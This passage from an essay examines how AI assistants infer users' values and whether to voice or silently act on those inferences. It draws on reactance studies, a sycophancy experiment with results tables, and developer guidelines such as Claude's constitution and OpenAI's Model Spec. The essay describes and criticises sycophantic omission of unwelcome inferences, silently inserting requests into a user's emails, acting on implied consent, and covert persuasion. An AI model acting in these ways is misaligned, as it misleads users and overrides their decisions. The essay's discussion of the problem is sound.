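Politeness reduced anger and the sense of threat, and it persuaded people best. But even the direct chatbot provoked little anger on average, though a few people reacted strongly. One described reactance to a message they accepted as right, saying the direct chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct."

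However, that participant was imagining the situation, and the chatbot had given an order. None of the chatbots inferred anything, because the researchers had supplied both the resolution and the plan that broke it. The experiment shows how people respond when a chatbot gives advice based on a conflict it has been told about. An assistant that only mentions the conflict might provoke less reactance, or more if the user didn't expect it to have that information.

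The researchers also told the direct chatbot that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two could explain why the alternative was better. Some of the advantage of politeness could therefore come from the reasons, although participants mostly commented on the tone.

Many participants found the polite chatbot bland, and several found it condescending. Some preferred the chatbot that seemed to let criticism slip, because it challenged them, while others felt shamed by it. An assistant that copied these slips would also be pretending that its deliberate criticism was an accident.

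Reminding users that they are free to refuse is simpler than adding politeness and may work better. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which a direct request followed by this reminder seemed less threatening than a polite request, and more people complied. The pharmacist's assistant could follow its remark about bedtime with "It's your decision, and the email is ready to send."

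How people react also depends on the subject. Some participants objected to a chatbot urging them to vote because they thought it was none of its business. Cox and colleagues suggest asking permission before raising such subjects, for example by asking whether the user wants a reminder about local elections. The pharmacist's assistant could ask whether she wants to hear anything from earlier chats that might be relevant to the job. She could then decide whether to hear the inference, although that is hard to decide without knowing what it is.

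### Explanations and unprompted help

Giving evidence for a guess makes it easier to correct, but explanations don't reliably reduce reactance. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people videos of someone using eight invented apps, including a film recommender, a car navigation system and a thermostat. Half the participants saw versions that explained the app's choices. Separately, half saw an icon and a message indicating that AI was analysing the user's data.

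Explanations had no overall effect on reactance. They lowered it by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale for the navigation system but raised it by about 0.26 points for the thermostat. Drawing attention to the AI made no overall difference either, but it raised reactance to the film recommender by about 0.28 points.

Sankaran and colleagues suggest that explanations help most when people have to act on a recommendation immediately and feel the consequences. That fits the navigation system but not the thermostat, which also has immediate effects. A driver who learns that a road is closed can use that information to decide whether to turn. The thermostat adjusts the temperature by itself, so an explanation may only remind people that they had no say. If that is right, the pharmacist would welcome the assistant's reasons more before she sends the email than after the assistant has written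 to her manager.

These results are fairly weak evidence about what users feel, because participants watched somebody else use the apps. They judged whether each app might frustrate or anger "the user", so the questionnaire measured the reactance they expected in others.

Assistants that start conversations or act unprompted may provoke more reactance. In research by Pizzi and others, cited by Sankaran and colleagues, people felt more reactance towards a digital assistant that didn't seem human, especially when it started the interaction. The energy-saving studies found more reactance when the assistant seemed more human. Timing also seems to matter. In a study cited by Cox and colleagues, prompts to spend less time on social media provoked reactance when they didn't suit what the person was doing. The pharmacist may tolerate a remark about bedtime while she is considering the promotion,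 but not while she is at her daughter's swimming lesson.

*How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* (Oh, Nah and Yang) surveyed 297 people about the AI applications they used. The more autonomous people thought these were, the more threatened they felt and the more reactance they reported. They also considered the more autonomous applications more personalised, which cancelled out the negative effect of reactance on their attitudes. Users can therefore like an assistant and still feel that it threatens their freedom, so a company that measures only satisfaction could miss this. The survey can't show that autonomy caused either response.

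People who felt more in charge of their own actions perceived a greater threat as applications seemed more autonomous, which Brehm's theory would predict. This finding is relevant to users like the pharmacist, who may be used to making her own decisions.

### Leaving out what users won't like

The assistant could most easily avoid an argument with the pharmacist by congratulating her and writing the email. Leaving out the conflict is good judgement if the assistant has nothing useful to add, but it is sycophancy if the assistant does so because users prefer replies that agree with them. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter people even when an independent opinion would help them more, and it can include avoiding unwelcome inferences. A user may find this hard to spot because the reply contains nothing false.

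In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how much people like an assistant that is willing to disagree. They created four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini by varying its instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. Two sycophantic versions supported the user to different degrees, and an ordinary version had no special instructions.

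All four did about equally well on neutral knowledge questions but differed when a user pressured them or made a doubtful assumption.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Accepted the user's framing of a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 60% | 50% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 59% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 72% |

The last column comes from requests for personal advice, descriptions of conflicts, and statements containing assumptions that a good adviser might question. "Help me accept this promotion" also contains the assumption that she wants to accept it. The ordinary version did not question such assumptions about half the time.

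In one of two studies with users, 200 people each discussed three questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the assistant. The objective version scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the ordinary version on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

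Naveed and Fain did not separate disagreement from tone, so the apparent penalty for disagreeing may be partly due to tone. The objective version may have sounded colder, and a warm assistant that disagreed just as often might have scored better. They also measured accuracy on different tasks, so the results don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

The researchers didn't measure reactance, but their data show little sign of a boomerang effect. People who had talked to the objective version moved towards a more extreme opinion in 19% of discussions, compared with 28% for the ordinary version. If disagreement had provoked people to defend their positions, the figure for the objective version would probably have been higher. People who talked to that version also became less confident more often, in 14% of discussions compared with 4%. In the second study, 198 people got feedback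 on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

Users therefore seem able to dislike an assistant's disagreement without rebelling against it. If so, companies that train assistants on users' ratings could teach them to leave out inferences that users would have found useful but not enjoyable. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* argues that the harm goes beyond a bad answer, because an assistant that keeps validating its users removes the friction another person would provide, and the flattery changes the users themselves. Naveed and Fain cite a supporting experiment by Cheng and others, in which people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI were more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

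### What developers ask of their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should consider the goals behind a request as well as the request itself. It should respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

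These rules favour writing the pharmacist's acceptance, because her request is clear and the career is hers, but they also allow Claude to add a remark. In one of the document's examples, a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix the bug as asked. In another, a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. Neither example shows how sure Claude should be of an unstated value before bringing it up.

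Askell and colleagues also say that it is fine for users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want a lesson in programming. The same test could apply to using inferences about values, but it would be partly circular, because Claude would have to infer what the user would endorse on reflection, and that kind of inference is the hardest to check.

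OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The most relevant rules here are in the October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and prohibits using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The spec also tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask where appropriate. Its example of a mistake is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The latest revision is from August 2026, and the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises, and models' capabilities and limits.

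Many of the Model Spec's default rules are "guidelines", which context or a user's history can override without the user saying anything. OpenAI presents this as a way to avoid paternalism. Someone who has always wanted short answers shouldn't have to keep asking for them. But this also lets an assistant adapt silently to past behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to what people endorse, as with the television viewer who wishes he read more. The rule doesn't seem to permit the unexplained sentence in the pharmacist's email, because she explicitly asked for an acceptance, and an explicit request ranks above a guideline.

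Both companies also warn against sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes OpenAI's early 2025 aim for models to be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". These documents describe intentions, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Naveed and Fain tested an ordinary OpenAI model released more than a year after that quotation. On one set of questions, it agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral.

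### What users can see and change

ChatGPT's editable memory summary gives users some control over the inferences it lists. However, a pharmacist's summary might list only that she has two daughters and works shifts. Both facts would be correct, so she would have nothing to edit, even if the assistant had inferred her priorities from them.

ChatGPT users can also choose a base style and tone and adjust qualities such as warmth and the use of emoji. This could reduce irritation, as politeness did in Cox and colleagues' experiment, but a warmer assistant can still draw the same inferences. Cox and colleagues suggest asking new users whether they want something more like a coach or an assistant. They cite evidence that people who expect an assertive agent resist it less. Someone who has asked for a coach has also agreed in advance to some unwelcome remarks.

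A setting for values might let users choose whether the assistant may bring up conflicts between a request and earlier chats, and on which subjects. The pharmacist could allow it for her finances but not her family. That would give her more relevant control than choosing a tone, though she would have to predict what she will later want to hear.

Control matters more when an assistant can send emails or make bookings. In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for such agents to the Model Spec. An agent should act only within a scope agreed with the user, covering what it may do, which smaller goals it may pursue and what it may spend. It should also prefer reversible actions, minimize disruption and tell the user about anything irreversible. Under these principles, an agent could draft a message to the pharmacist's manager but shouldn't send it without the pharmacist's agreement.

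OpenAI allows the agreement to be implicit, which is the weak point. An agent that has inferred that she puts her children first might also infer that she would approve of a message protecting her evenings. It would then be using one uncertain guess, about her values, to justify another, about her consent. Asking for explicit approval whenever an action depends on an inferred value would prevent this, but it would mean more interruptions.

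Some products also show users what an assistant is about to do. Since March 2026, ChatGPT can show a plan before it finishes a long answer, so that the user can redirect it. If the plan for the pharmacist's email included "ask to limit overnight travel", she could remove that step before it affected the draft, though she still might not learn why it was there.

### Whether to adapt without saying so

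A good argument for silent adaptation is that people constantly adapt to one another without announcing it. A friend who knows that the pharmacist likes to be home by seven will suggest an early dinner, and she would find it odd if he explained his reasoning every time. Silence also avoids one kind of over-acceptance, because a description she never sees can't make her doubt her own priorities.

The objection is that she can't contest an inference she never sees, and the assistant may make that inference look more accurate over time. If it keeps adding requests for less travel to her emails and she keeps sending them, her history will contain growing evidence that she dislikes travelling. If the assistant learns from that history, it will become more confident in its guess, even though it wrote the requests itself. Her friend is less likely to make this mistake, because he sees her outside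 their dinner plans and she can easily ask why he always suggests six o'clock.

A company could list its inferences on a page where users can read and edit them, without interrupting anyone. This would help users who look at the page. However, in the experiments with adjustable algorithms, very little control was enough to get people to accept them, so an edit button might reassure users without correcting many mistakes.

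A better rule would make disclosure depend on what the adaptation changes. If the assistant suggests a phone call at lunchtime because the user is usually busy at bedtime, she can easily pick another time, so little is lost if the assistant doesn't explain why. If the adaptation changes a decision she makes, or what she tells other people in her own name, the assistant should say so. The boundary is not always clear, since simply listing three job options in a particular order may influence her decision.

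### Whether resistance is worth reducing

Cox and colleagues found that politeness made people less likely to feel that the chatbot was threatening their freedom and more likely to do what it suggested. This could help an assistant make a good suggestion less annoying, but it could equally help someone sell the pharmacist a management course she doesn't need, because the method doesn't depend on the suggestion being good. Cox and colleagues warn that companies or advertisers could use persuasive chatbots for their own benefit. An assistant trained to provoke as little reactance as possible may learn to steer people in ways they don't notice.

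On this view, resistance is a useful defence, and a person who feels pushed should slow down and ask who benefits. But reactance is a poor guide to whether an algorithm is wrong. It made one participant want to stay up watching television out of spite, while people in the recommender experiments moved their ratings towards predictions that researchers had falsified. Tone and a visible attempt at persuasion seem to trigger it more reliably than error does, so the pharmacist may accept a wrong inference about her from a charming assistant after resisting a correct one from a rude assistant.

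Reactance may warn people about a bad guess, which is a reason to give them better defences before weakening it. People can judge a guess more easily if they can see the evidence, know who gains from it and refuse it without penalty. Polite wording makes a guess less irritating, but without these protections it may also remove the warning.

An assistant can also fail people by being too cautious. If the pharmacist has overlooked how much the job would take her away from her daughters, an assistant that never questions a stated wish will help her do something she may regret. Critics can reply that the assistant has no standing to decide which of her wishes is the real one. Her chats show six months of shift problems, but she also knows about her marriage, her finances and how long she has wanted the job. Her wish to accept may come from careful thought, and her complaints about bedtime may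 be a passing feeling.

This is a strong argument against overriding her, but a weaker one against mentioning the conflict. A single remark leaves the judgement to her and may supply a consideration she missed. Repeating it is riskier, since Sensenig and Brehm's students moved away from their own opinions mainly when they expected more presumptuous notes. The assistant should drop the subject once she has answered, and remember her answer so that it doesn't raise the same conflict again.

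Developers would also need a better measure of success than complaints or satisfaction. They could mix in guesses about other people, as Deezer did, and test whether users can tell right guesses from wrong ones. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of the guesses are right and developers compare two ways of presenting them.

| | Smooth wording | Wording that invites checking |
|---|---|---|
| Right guesses that users accept | 90% | 85% |
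| Wrong guesses that users accept | 70% | 20% |
| All guesses that users accept | 86% | 72% |
| Guesses that users judge correctly | 78% | 84% |

A company that counted acceptances would choose the smooth wording, although it leaves more users with false beliefs about themselves. The other wording leads users to reject twice as many guesses, and most of the additional rejections are correct. Researchers would still have to establish which guesses about values are right, and a guess based on a stranger's chats may also fit the user. But they could at least detect an assistant whose users accept almost anything it tells them about themselves.
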